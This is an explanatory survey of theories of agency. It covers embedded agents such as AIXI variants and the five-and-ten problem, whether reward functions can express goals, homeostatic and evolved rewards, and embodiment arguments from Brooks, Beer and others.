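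Because the environment can read the agent's code, for any agent there is an environment that always gives it a reward of 0 and gives every other agent a reward of 1. No agent can therefore do as well as every other agent in every environment. AIXI has the highest possible score on Legg's measure of intelligence, but that measure is defined for agents that are separate from their environment.

In the second step, the environment also runs the code. The value of an agent then depends on what happens to its part of the world:

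*V*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ₋₁) = Σ *ρ*(*π*ₜ | *π*₁…*π*ₜ₋₁) × [*γ*ₜ*u*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ) + *V*(*π*₁…*π*ₜ)]

Here *π*ₜ is the content of the agent's part of the world at time *t*, and the sum covers all possible contents. The function *ρ* gives the probability of each under the laws of the environment, *u* scores the history so far from 0 to 1, and *γ*ₜ is the weight of step *t*. The best agent is the starting program with the highest value among those within some maximum length.

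Orseau and Ring illustrate this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on their neighbors' states. The agent starts as a square of cells containing a pattern that they call its heart. The score is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 afterward. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy it. If successive steps have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a heart that lasts two steps is worth 3/4, and one that lasts forever is worth 1. The best starting program may need to detect and avoid gliders.

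The formula no longer contains actions or observations. The only choice left is the starting program, which the programmers choose, and they too are part of the environment. Orseau and Ring acknowledge that the boundary between the agent and its surroundings may soon blur, so that *π*ₜ just marks whatever part of the world somebody wants to score. They also admit that their framework might be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the interaction loop.

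The formula covers everything that can happen to an agent but does little to distinguish agents from other patterns, which is a serious weakness in a theory of agents. In the Game of Life, a square block of four live cells stays as it is unless something hits it. If gliders never came, the block would be as good at staying intact as any program that detected them. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) raise a similar doubt in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. The formula seems to them to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they think it assumes too little to be a convincing theory of intelligence.

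### Choosing from the inside

In *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, Soares divides the difficulty into two problems. The first is how an agent can use its observations to infer what kind of universe contains and computes it. The second is how the agent can learn to achieve its goals in that universe.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain what makes this hard by comparing two imaginary agents. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, affects the game only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She has no well-defined input and output channels, and she is smaller than her environment. She can reason about and improve herself, and she is made of the same sort of parts as everything else. These features are connected. For instance, a world much larger than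 Emmy might contain copies of her, which would make it unclear whether her decision controls one body or several.

For Alexei, choosing means working out what each action would lead to and taking the best one. This requires a function from actions to results. Emmy has no such function, because her own action is one more fact about the world, and she will take only one. If she calculates the probability of a result *B* given an action *A* in the usual way, she needs

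P(*B* | *A*) = P(*B* and *A*) / P(*A*)

If she knows herself well enough to be certain that she won't do *A*, this is 0/0.

Their "five-and-ten problem" shows that reasoning by proof can fail too. An agent can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and its goal is to get as much money as possible. It looks for a proof that "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*", for some *x* greater than *y*. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise.

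Consider the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing". If a proof of it exists, the agent will find the proof and take the $5, so the first half of the statement will be true. The second half will also be true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true when its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. The agent can therefore prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, the agent can then prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

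Demski and Garrabrant admit that they biased the example by making $5 the choice that follows a proof and $10 the default. The example is also unlike most of what people call agents, since a thermostat does not prove theorems about itself, and a person offered the two bills takes the $10. The problem concerns the theory of ideal choice. We can say exactly what it means for Alexei to choose well, but the same account fails for an agent that knows enough about itself.

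### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter study the most direct way to put AIXI inside its world. Ordinary AIXI predicts what the environment will return after each action. Their "joint AIXI" treats actions and percepts (observations and rewards) as one sequence and uses the same kind of hypothesis to predict all of it. Others had usually assumed, without proof, that this would fail.

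Joint AIXI's choices are harder to compute than any process among its hypotheses, so those hypotheses do not include the process that generates the sequence. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses the actions. They show that in a very simple environment, which returns each action (0 or 1) as the reward, some series of actions keep joint AIXI's predictor from ever becoming permanently confident of this rule. The probability it gives to the whole series of correct rewards shrinks toward zero, whereas the ordinary AIXI predictor keeps that probability above a fixed positive level.

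Their positive result requires a small change to the predictor, which normally reserves some probability for the sequence ending. If one rescales its predictions so that the probabilities of the possible next symbols add up to 1, it eventually learns to predict any deterministic, computable environment that never stops responding, even if an adversary chooses the actions. It is an open question whether anything similar holds for environments with an element of chance.

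These results concern prediction and do not show how much reward joint AIXI would earn. The actions that defeat the original predictor form an incomputable sequence, and Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such a sequence. Its supposed failure is therefore only partly established. They think more highly of "reflective AIXI", an earlier proposal that lets environments contain agents of the same kind, though it still assumes unlimited computation.

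Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, also study agents that predict themselves, but focus mainly on agents that have to predict one another. They call an agent together with its environment a "universe". Each agent assigns a probability to every universe on its list, predicts its own actions as well as its percepts, and learns from both.

The main assumption, called a "grain of truth", is that the agent's list includes the true universe. The agent's predictions then become accurate, and a group of such agents settles into behavior that is nearly optimal for each agent by its own beliefs. The assumption is hard to satisfy because adding agent A to agent B's list can change how B acts, and so make A's list wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a predictor can avoid this circularity while still covering every computable universe.

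Predicting oneself matters most when other agents are similar. Suppose two copies of an agent each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. A separated agent treats the other's choice as fixed, and defecting then scores more points whatever that choice is. An embedded agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. If it expects the other to match its choice with probability *p*, its expected score is 3*p* for cooperating and *p* + 5(1 − *p*) for defecting. Cooperating is better when *p* is above 5/7, or about 0.71, and for exact copies *p* is 1.

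Such expectations can arise without anyone building them in. A universe in which two agents run the same program has a shorter description than one in which they run different programs, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses will tend to expect similarity.

However, being embedded doesn't by itself lead to cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues also have their agents choose whichever action would be the best news about the world. They mention a rival rule, causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes. Under that rule, the copies would not cooperate in this way. They also assume that the agent never gives any of its possible actions a probability of zero, so it is never certain of what it will do and Emmy's 0/0 does not arise. Their universes still produce a regular series of actions and percepts, so the theory does not cover Emmy's lack of fixed channels.

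### Agents smaller than their world

*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the environment's size relative to the agent. According to the big world hypothesis, the world is so much bigger than any agent that an agent may be unable to learn a final best policy and should keep adapting. Researchers usually build this into experiments by limiting an agent's memory or computing power. Lewandowski and colleagues instead derive a limit from the agent's place inside its environment.

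They require an environment that can simulate any algorithm and in which every part changes by the same rule, based only on a finite neighborhood. The Game of Life meets both requirements. A cell's next state depends on itself and its eight neighbors, and its state two steps later depends on the 5-by-5 square of cells centered on it.

An agent is then a finite region of the environment, with cells for its input *x*, its output *y* and its internal state *θ*:

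*y* = *π*(*x*; *θ*)

*θ*′ = *u*(*x*; *θ*)

These are essentially Poole and Mackworth's "command" and "remember", except that the environment now carries out both. If the internal state occupies *n* cells, each on or off, it has at most 2ⁿ possible values, so the agent cannot produce some series of inputs and outputs. A larger region can do more but is still finite, while the grid is infinite. In traditional reinforcement learning, by contrast, one can in principle enlarge an agent until it has more capacity than its environment.

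Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that the region behaves exactly like an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent facing a partially observable MDP if, over some fixed number of steps, the outside affects the internal cells only through the input cells. This seems the most useful result of the three 2025 papers for defining an agent, because it describes when an embedded agent has a boundary like Alexei's. A glider that struck the internal cells without passing through the input cells would violate the condition.

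Their argument for continual learning is weaker. They propose that agents should maximize "interactivity":

interactivity = *K*(future behavior) − *K*(future behavior | past behavior)

*K* is the length of the shortest program that produces the behavior, and in the second term the program can also use the agent's past. Endless repetition scores low because both terms are small, and random behavior scores low because both are large, since knowing the past does not shorten the program. A high score requires behavior that is complex but predictable from the agent's past.

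They prove that an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and that an agent that tries to maximize a practical version of interactivity does worse if it stops learning. But the practical version measures how much learning reduces the agent's prediction errors, so an agent that stops learning scores zero almost by definition. The result doesn't show that an agent with a different aim, such as a thermostat, would benefit from learning forever.

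Their experiments also do not put an agent in a big world, since the agents observed only their own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity and did better as they grew, while the performance of a standard type of nonlinear network collapsed. This is a useful test of learning methods, but it shows little about the effect of being inside a larger environment.

### When the separation is harmless

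Designers lose almost nothing by treating a chess program as separate from its environment. The program receives positions and returns moves, and no legal move can rewrite the program. The program can also store the complete position, so it doesn't matter that the rest of the world is larger.

Even in chess, a program's own computation affects the game if there is a clock, because the time it spends thinking counts against it. Russell and Norvig's category of semidynamic environments covers this case, but AIXI's formula does not account for thinking time. As Orseau and Ring point out, a machine that tried to follow the formula would compute forever and never move. Designers usually handle the clock by giving the program a time limit, which is much simpler than modeling the program as part of the world.

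The can-collecting robot's battery presumably powers the program that decides when to recharge, so a flat battery stops the agent itself. The MDP still works because it represents the shutdown and rescue as one event, after which the program continues unchanged. If a rescue sometimes erased what the program had learned, the model would give the wrong values, as in the magnet example.

The bacterium cannot be completely separated from its environment. The sugar it swims toward supplies material and energy for the machinery that steers it, and a poison can damage that machinery without passing through any sensor. A biologist studying a few seconds of swimming can still treat the receptors as an input channel, since the rest of the cell changes little in that time. The coding agent can alter itself by an ordinary action, because the files it edits may include the notes it will load in its next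 session.

Still, Franklin and Graesser's phrase "part of its environment" is not a good test of whether something is an agent. If the environment is the physical world, everything anyone has built passes. But a chess program fails if its environment is only a chessboard, even though it chooses its moves the same way under either description. The phrase is more useful as a warning that theories of choice can go wrong when they assume an agent's decision rule will survive whatever the agent does.

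## Whose goals the agent pursues

Engineers chose the can-collecting robot's rewards, whereas the bacterium has needs that nobody chose for it. Whether this difference matters depends on what makes a goal an agent's own, and researchers have given three answers.

### Three sources of goals

In the engineering tradition, people supply the goal and the agent works out how to reach it. Maes's definition in *Artificial life meets entertainment* refers to the tasks that somebody designed the agent to do. For Maes, an autonomous agent decides how to serve its goals but needn't decide what they are. Reinforcement learning divides the work in a similar way. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to use rewards to specify what they want done, but not how to do it. A chess program should get +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but nothing for capturing pieces, because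 it might otherwise find a way to capture pieces while losing the game.

The best argument for this arrangement is that it makes success clear, because designers can compare what the system does with what they wanted. It also leaves the agent free to find methods they never thought of. The drawback is that the designers must get the reward right. If being rescued carries no penalty, for example, the robot runs its battery flat.

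Franklin and Graesser count an agenda as the agent's own whether it evolved or came from a designer. They don't argue for this at length, but a good argument for it is that nobody chooses their first goals. A baby's hunger comes from evolution, and many adult ambitions come from parents and teachers. We still think that people eat and study for themselves. If an inherited drive can be a person's own, it seems arbitrary to say that a robot's drive isn't its own because an engineer put it there.

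Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent's norms to come from its own need to persist. The threat to its persistence need not be immediate. An animal that eats long before it would starve is correcting an imbalance before it becomes a more direct danger. This account's strength is that it explains why success matters to the system itself, whether or not anyone observes it.

### When a reward can express a goal

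Reinforcement learning needs a way to write goals as numbers. According to Sutton's reward hypothesis, we can think of everything we mean by goals and purposes as maximizing expected total reward, where each reward is a single number the agent receives. This has worked for many tasks. For example, a reward of −1 for every step spent in a maze encourages a robot to escape quickly.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly when the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, and between gambles that lead to different histories with known probabilities. They prove that a reward function can express these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms.

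| Axiom | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two options, one is better or they are equally good | Having no way to compare justice with mercy |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Preferring tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better | Preferring an apple to a banana, but preferring a coin toss for a banana or chocolate to one for an apple or chocolate |
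| Continuity | If B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Preferring $2 to $1, but refusing any risk of death, however small, to get the extra dollar |
| Temporal *γ*-indifference | Adding the same first step to two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Wanting to press a different button in each of two rooms |

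The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice. They guarantee that one can assign every history a number, its utility, so that preferred gambles have higher expected utility. These utilities are enough to define a kind of reward, since one can reward each step by how much it raises the utility of the history so far. But calculating this reward may require remembering the entire history.

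With the fifth axiom, the reward depends only on the latest step. If *u* is utility, *r* is the reward for a step and *γ* is the discount that applies after it, then

*u*(step, then *h*) = *r*(step) + *γ*(step) × *u*(*h*)

where *h* is the rest of the history. The preferences themselves determine the discount.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) shows that some tasks have no suitable reward of this kind, and the two-room example is adapted from it. Suppose a robot visits one room and then the other, and should press red in one and green in the other, in either order. The better button in the second room is whichever one the robot didn't press in the first, so the first press can reverse the preference between them. Under the fifth axiom, a first step can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. Including the last button pressed in the state solves this, because the reward can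 then depend on it.

Completeness is more controversial. Abel and colleagues ask how anyone could measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. Hamidi and Deacon argue that evolution violates the axiom too, because grass and grasshoppers live in different ways and there is no fact about which is better. This argument seems weak because the axiom concerns the preferences behind one goal, and a grasshopper can have complete preferences about its own life even if nobody can rank grasshoppers against grass.

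Bowling and colleagues apply their theorem to two cases. In one, the agent holds the preferences, which concern its own observations. In the other, a designer holds them and sends the agent a reward, which may depend on things the agent can't observe. Because the theorem holds in both cases, we can use it to determine whether a reward can express a goal, but not whose goal it is.

### A foraging plan that no reward singles out

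Hamidi and Deacon have a better argument against the reward hypothesis, based on their view that biological goals are constraints. An animal's bodily variables have lethal limits, so it may have to gather food without exceeding a certain level of risk. Its best plan may then be to forage only half the time.

Suppose foraging brings 2 units of food at a risk of 0.2, resting brings no food and no risk, and the expected risk may not exceed 0.1. If the animal forages with probability *q*, its expected food is 2*q* units and its expected risk is 0.2*q*. The risk limit caps *q* at 0.5, so the best plan is to forage half the time.

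A designer might try to produce this plan by rewarding food and penalizing risk. The table shows the expected reward, which is food minus the penalty weight times the risk.

| Plan | Food | Risk | Reward if the price is 5 | Reward if the price is 10 | Reward if the price is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always rest | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** | **0** |
| Forage half the time | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | **0** | −0.5 |
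| Always forage | 2 | 0.2 | **1** | **0** | −1 |

If the penalty for each unit of risk is below 10, the animal should always forage, and if it is above 10, it should always rest. At exactly 10, every plan is equally good, including the forbidden ones. More generally, if the reward is *a* for each unit of food and *b* for each unit of risk, the expected total is *q*(2*a* + 0.2*b*). This total rises steadily with *q*, falls steadily, or stays at zero, so it never has a single peak at *q* = 0.5.

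The goal breaks the independence axiom because mixing two plans equally with a third can reverse the preference between them. Always resting is better than always foraging, which exceeds the limit. If each plan is mixed half and half with resting, the first is still always resting, but the second becomes foraging half the time, which is better because it is allowed and brings more food.

The limit also breaks continuity. Foraging half the time is better than always resting, which is better than always foraging. But any gamble between the best and worst of these plans exceeds the limit if there is any chance of getting the worst, so no such gamble is exactly as good as always resting. Bowling and colleagues use a different example to show that limits on expected quantities can break both axioms.

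Including yesterday's action in the state partly solves this problem. A designer could then give a reward of 2 for foraging after a day of rest, 0 for resting, and −5 for foraging two days in a row. The best plan would be to forage every other day, with an average risk of 0.1. However, the designer has to find this plan before writing the reward, and the reward then specifies how to reach the goal, which Sutton and Barto advise against. If the risk of foraging fell to 0.1, foraging every day would best serve the original goal, but this reward would still penalize it.

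It is less clear that real animals have goals like this. An animal might treat death as very bad, and an ordinary reward can express that. A limit on *expected* risk makes more sense for someone responsible for many cases, such as a taxi company that wants to keep its accident rate below a set level. So the example shows that some sensible goals fall outside the reward hypothesis, but it doesn't show that hunger is one of them.

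### Rewards from evolution and from the body

Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* that reinforcement learning does not specify the source of rewards. Two proposals specify a source, and both bring the goal closer to the agent.

The first is that evolution selects the reward. Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish an agent's reward from its fitness, which stands for reproductive success. An agent learns from its reward throughout its life, and afterward a separate function *F* scores its whole history *h*. The best reward function is the one that gives the highest expected fitness:

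best *r* = arg max(*r*) E[*F*(*h*)]

Here E is the average over the environments the agent might be born into and the lives it might lead there.

Singh and colleagues tested this in a simulated 6-by-6 grid with boxes in two of its corners. The agent had to open a closed box and eat at once, before the prey escaped. Its fitness was the number of times it ate. In one version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps, but the boxes were empty for the first 10,000. They tried 54,000 reward functions.

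In this version, the best reward function gave the agent 0.5 just after a meal if both boxes were open and 0.3 if only one was. When the agent was hungry, it got −0.01 while a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise, so opening a box was worthwhile even when there was no food. The agent spent the first half of its life playing with the boxes, and by the time the food appeared it knew how to find and open them. Over its lifetime it ate more than an agent with the best reward function based only on eating.

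The winner had to do at least as well as rewards based only on eating, because the search included them. More interestingly, the winner rewarded something that had no fitness value of its own. This may help explain why hungry rats sometimes explore instead of eating, and why monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. It also shows that an agent's goal can differ from the standard that selected it, but in this case people chose both the standard and the list of possible rewards.

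The second proposal derives rewards from the body's needs. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give each bodily variable, such as temperature or blood sugar, a set point *h*\*, its ideal value. An animal's "drive" measures how far its current state *H* is from the set points:

*D*(*H*) = (Σ |*hᵢ*\* − *hᵢ*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

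The sum covers all the variables, and *n* and *m* are constants that determine how quickly the drive grows. If an outcome changes the body's state by *K*, its reward is the reduction in drive:

*r* = *D*(*H*) − *D*(*H* + *K*)

Suppose only water is out of balance, its set point is 10, *n* is 4 and *m* is 2. The drive is then the square of the distance from 10. The value of a 2-unit drink depends on how thirsty the animal is.

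| Water before drinking | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

If the very thirsty animal is also 6 units short of food, the reward for the same drink falls from 20 to about 11.5. This fits evidence that one strong need reduces the appeal of things that satisfy another.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximizes these rewards also minimizes its total deviation from the set points, provided it discounts future rewards. Without discounting, gains and losses cancel out, and the total reward depends only on where the animal starts and ends. An animal that stayed healthy all week would then get the same total reward as one that nearly died on Wednesday and recovered by Sunday.

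The theory also explains how animals learn to prepare for a disturbance. Alcohol lowers body temperature, but in one experiment, animals given it after a distinctive cue each day gradually cooled less. When the cue came without the alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin reproduced this pattern with a simulated agent that learned to warm itself in advance because doing so reduced later deviations from normal temperature.

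### Borrowed set points

In the 2026 version of their paper, Hamidi and Deacon argue that neither proposal makes the goal the agent's own. If an engineer writes the reward, the agent's norms are "borrowed". Rewarding curiosity doesn't help, because an engineer wrote that reward too. Keramati and Gutkin explain the reward by set points, which they treat as products of evolution, but evolution can't be the final explanation because it has no goals and needs things that already survive and reproduce.

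Hamidi and Deacon therefore look for the source of norms in thermodynamics, the physics of energy and disorder. A candle flame or a convection cell uses up the conditions it depends on as fast as possible, whereas an agent has to hold this process back. This requirement gives a reason to exclude the candle flame, which Barandiaran and colleagues' numbered clauses seemed to admit.

Their model is a simple virus-like structure, which Deacon calls an autogen. It combines a chemical process in which molecules speed up one another's production with another in which molecules assemble into a container. Alone, either process would soon run out. But the first also produces the material for the container, and the container stops the first process from running unchecked. If the container breaks, the chemistry can rebuild it. The autogen can succeed or fail at persisting, and nobody has to supply that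 standard. Hamidi and Deacon think that heredity came later, when molecules such as DNA took over some of the work of preserving the arrangement.

They admit that they haven't shown how such a process could start evolution-like dynamics in a brain, and that their minimal account isn't enough to explain human agency, but they consider it a necessary first step.

The argument is stronger against machines than against animals. A programmer can give a simulated animal any set point, including one that would kill a real animal, and the program will run just as well. Evolution shaped a real animal's set points, but that alone doesn't make them borrowed, because dehydration harms the animal however its thirst evolved. Hamidi and Deacon are right that the origin of self-maintaining systems needs an explanation, but we don't need that explanation to know that water is good for a dehydrated animal.

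### Does the origin make a difference?

An engineer may reply that where an agent's goals come from doesn't affect what it does. Singh and colleagues say that the source and meaning of rewards are irrelevant to the theory and algorithms of reinforcement learning. Suppose an engineer writes a reward function for one robot, and simulated evolution produces the same function for an otherwise identical robot. In the same circumstances, the two robots will behave alike, apart from chance.

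This is correct, and an engineer needs nothing more to predict a robot's next move. But behavior is weak evidence about whose goal it is, since a reward that is always zero fits any behavior. Barandiaran and colleagues, citing work by Rohde and Stewart, say that studying the mechanisms inside a system gives claims about norms a firmer basis. The reply also assumes a fixed reward function, but systems whose goals have different sources may behave differently when their needs change.

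One could test this by altering a bacterium's genes so that it can live on a sugar it previously couldn't use, without changing its receptors. If its swimming depends only on a fixed circuit from receptors to flagella, it will keep ignoring the sugar. If its swimming is sensitive to its metabolism, it may start gathering near the sugar. An agent built on Keramati and Gutkin's formula would fall between these two cases, because it would respond to changes in the bodily variables on its list but not to needs left off it.

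Animals seem to pursue signs of what they need, and these signs can mislead them. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, thirsty animals learned to work a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered the same amount straight to the stomach. Yet they stopped drinking after taking in a certain total amount, whichever way the water arrived. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste gives an animal an estimate of how much an outcome will reduce its need. This would also explain the appeal of saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* makes the related proposal that a nutrient's power to reinforce behavior should vary with appetite.

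These tests can distinguish a fixed goal from one that follows the system's needs. They can't show that a goal had no designer, because an engineer could build a robot that monitors its own wear and changes its behavior accordingly. Another test is to stop a system from meeting its standard and see what happens to the system. A thermostat remains intact when its heater is disconnected, but a starving bacterium eventually dies and no longer has any needs.

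Whether an agent must depend on its goals in this way is a question about how to use the word "agent", so no experiment can decide it. It seems reasonable to let a goal set by a designer count toward agency, as Franklin and Graesser do, and to say separately whether the system itself loses anything if it fails.

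## Whether an agent needs a body

Some researchers think only something with a living body can be an agent. A thirsty animal that finds no water suffers because it has such a body. Others require only a physical body, which a robot also has, and still others think software can be an agent without a body. These researchers also use "embodied" in different senses, so they seem to disagree more than they do. Many are discussing intelligence or cognition rather than agency, and an argument about intelligence may not settle what an agent is.

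### What "embodied" can mean

*What's that Thing Called Embodiment?* (Ziemke, 2003) identifies six notions of embodiment in cognitive science and AI. The broadest is two-way coupling with an environment. Ziemke quotes a definition by Quick and colleagues, under which a system is embodied if it and its environment can each disturb the other's state for as long as both exist. This doesn't require a body in the ordinary sense, so a program that reads and writes files can qualify. The definition also covers Quick and colleagues' own example, a granite outcrop in the Antarctic, because the wind disturbs the rock and the rock disturbs the flow of air.

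Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, complains that nobody seems able to define embodiment without including trivial cases. According to Ziemke, Riegler's own definition requires a system to have gained competence in the environment where it developed. That would exclude a rock, but not a program that had organized itself.

A stricter notion requires a physical body, which excludes software but still includes the outcrop, along with chairs and tables. The definition could also require sensors and motors, but Ziemke finds it hard to say how these differ from any other channel through which a system and the world disturb each other. The same problem arose with the thermostat's bending metal strip.

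An even stricter notion requires a living body, which produces and maintains itself. Ziemke traces it to the biologist Jakob von Uexküll and to Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela. Uexküll observed that people build machines from ready-made parts, whereas an organism starts as a whole and grows its parts. Ziemke thinks only living things have this kind of body so far, although self-repairing materials might change that. Ziemke's other three notions concern a system's history, an organism-like shape, and the body's role in social interaction.

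| Sense of "embodied" | Test systems that qualify | Definitions of an agent that require it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-way coupling | All five, though the payroll program perhaps only while it runs | Jennings and colleagues; Franklin and Graesser |
| Physical body | Thermostat, can-collecting robot, bacterium | Brustoloni, in effect |
| Living body | Bacterium | Soto and Sonnenschein |

Barandiaran and colleagues fall between the last two rows, because they require self-maintenance but leave open whether only living bodies can achieve it. The history-based definition in reinforcement learning doesn't even require coupling, since it includes Legg and Hutter's random agent, which never responds to anything. In a later paper that Ziemke quotes, Franklin wrote that software without a body in the usual sense could be intelligent, but only if it was coupled with its environment.

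### Robots without central models

Rodney Brooks, who built the layered robot Herbert, made the best-known engineering case for bodies. In *Intelligence Without Reason* (1991), he calls situatedness and embodiment the two cornerstones of a new approach to AI. In the older approach, a robot planned its actions by consulting a central model of the world. Brooks thought that the design of ordinary computers had pushed AI toward this older approach, and that biological intelligence works in a completely different way.

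Brooks instead connected sensing closely to action through networks of simple elements. His *New Approaches to Robotics* reports that such systems had shown plans, goals and learning without the usual central representations. A robot that can look at a table doesn't need a stored map of where the table is. Ziemke quotes Brooks's slogan that "the world is its own best model", and also his argument in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world, which requires connecting the system to that world through sensors and actuators.

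The argument has three premises:

1. Robots can behave competently without a central model.
2. They can do this because they keep checking the world instead of relying on stored descriptions.
3. Only a physical body allows a system to keep checking the world.

The robots are good evidence for the first premise. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, a reply to Brooks, accepts that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, if perception picks out the right features for the task. But Kirsh thinks there is a limit to what a creature without concepts can do. The second premise explains where that limit might lie, because a robot can check only what is present. It can't, for example, look to see whether a corridor will be clear tomorrow.

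The third premise is the weakest. A program can open a file to check its contents instead of remembering them, using the file as its own best model. Any system that can repeatedly sense and act can benefit from repeated sensing as Brooks's robots do, so the argument supports coupling to an environment more than it supports having a physical body.

A better reason to want a physical body is that its shape can reduce the computation a task requires. Ziemke describes a small wheeled robot that Lund, Webb and Hallam built to model how crickets find one another by sound. It looked nothing like a cricket, but its two microphones were as far apart as a cricket's ears. This spacing reduced the processing it needed to respond to particular frequencies. A simulation could include the same effect, but the computer would have to calculate it, while in the real robot it results from the physics of sound.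 The robot's design made its task easier, but a worse-designed robot would still be just as much an agent.

### A task that seems to need memory

Randall Beer used simulations to study how much of an agent's behavior comes from its "brain". In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003), he analyzed an agent that caught circles and avoided diamonds as they fell toward it. Each sensor had its own neuron, which sent signals to five interconnected neurons. These drove two motor neurons, and the difference between their outputs moved the agent left or right. Beer used a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates evolution, to find connections that worked.

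Beer's approach treats the brain, body and environment as one dynamical system, which means a set of quantities that change together by fixed rules. In simplified form, let *n* be the state of the network, *x* the agent's position and *y* the object's position:

d*n*/d*t* = *f*(*n*, *s*(*x*, *y*))

d*x*/d*t* = *g*(*n*)

Here *s* is what the sensors register, which depends on the positions of the agent and the object. The network moves the agent, the movement changes what the agent senses, and this changes the network. Someone who knew only *f* could not work out that the agent avoids diamonds, because that also depends on the sensors, the motors and how objects fall.

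This approach suggests that an agent might not need any memory in its controller. Suppose the network has no state of its own and simply converts each sensor reading into a movement. The two equations reduce to one:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*s*(*x*, *y*))

The controller remembers nothing, but *x* remains, and its present value depends on every earlier movement. The agent's position can therefore store information.

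Suppose a robot stands halfway along a corridor with a door at each end. A lamp over one door lights up for a few seconds, and the robot must later leave by that door. The robot has two fixed rules. If a lamp is on, it moves toward the lamp, and otherwise it moves toward the nearer door. While the lamp is on, the robot rolls a little way toward it, so the correct door is the nearer one when the lamp goes out, and the robot keeps going. If somebody bolted the robot to the floor and asked it to point to the correct door after the lamp went out, the same controller would fail.

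In 2005, researchers tested a memoryless controller of this kind in a simulated agent, on two tasks that seemed to require internal states. In the first, the agent had to orient itself toward an object by sight, with either normal or inverted vision. A rule that brings the agent closer to the object with normal vision would seem to take it further away with inverted vision, so one would expect the controller to need a record of which condition it was in. In the second, the agent had to tell different objects apart, as Beer's agent did.

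The controller handled both tasks. The experimenters explained how by studying its immediate response to each input and then the agent's movement over time. What the agent sensed at any moment depended on its recent interactions with the environment, so it could respond differently to the same situation without storing anything internally. The experimenters could not have found this by studying the controller alone.

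The result is a good reason not to judge a system's abilities by its controller. It is a weaker reason to require a physical body, because both the agent and its surroundings were simulated. A program without internal memory could do the same by changing its working directory. The next list of files it received would depend on its new directory, just as the robot's next view depends on where it has rolled.

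### Agents that can die

A simulated body, unlike an animal's, may also be unable to die. In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) propose building reinforcement-learning agents that can die. They think this would help agents cope with unfamiliar conditions and give them a reason to care about others.

They describe two conditions, with names borrowed from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent's sensors, policy and actuators are part of the environment, which can change them. For instance, a simulated agent might need some resource to keep its eyesight sharp, or might lose a limb. "Being-towards-death" means that the agent will drift into a terminal state unless it acts to prevent this. In a terminal state, every action has the same result, and nobody resets the agent. The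 can-collecting robot isn't mortal in this sense as long as a person rescues it, but it would be if a flat battery shut it down forever.

Christov-Moore and colleagues argue that these conditions create a drive to stay within safe limits, and that the best way to do so over a long period is to keep many options open. They measure these options by empowerment. If the results of actions are certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. An agent that can reach eight states has 3 bits of empowerment, and one in a terminal state has none. In their account, the agent has to learn what causes what to preserve its options, and this knowledge carries over to new situations. Other agents can widen its options, which gives it a reason to protect those agents.

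Mortality alone does not imply a drive to survive. If a mortal can-collecting robot lost a point at every step, it would do best to run its battery flat. Something else has to make survival worthwhile, such as natural selection or an engineer's choice of reward. If an engineer chooses the reward, Hamidi and Deacon's objection about borrowed norms still applies.

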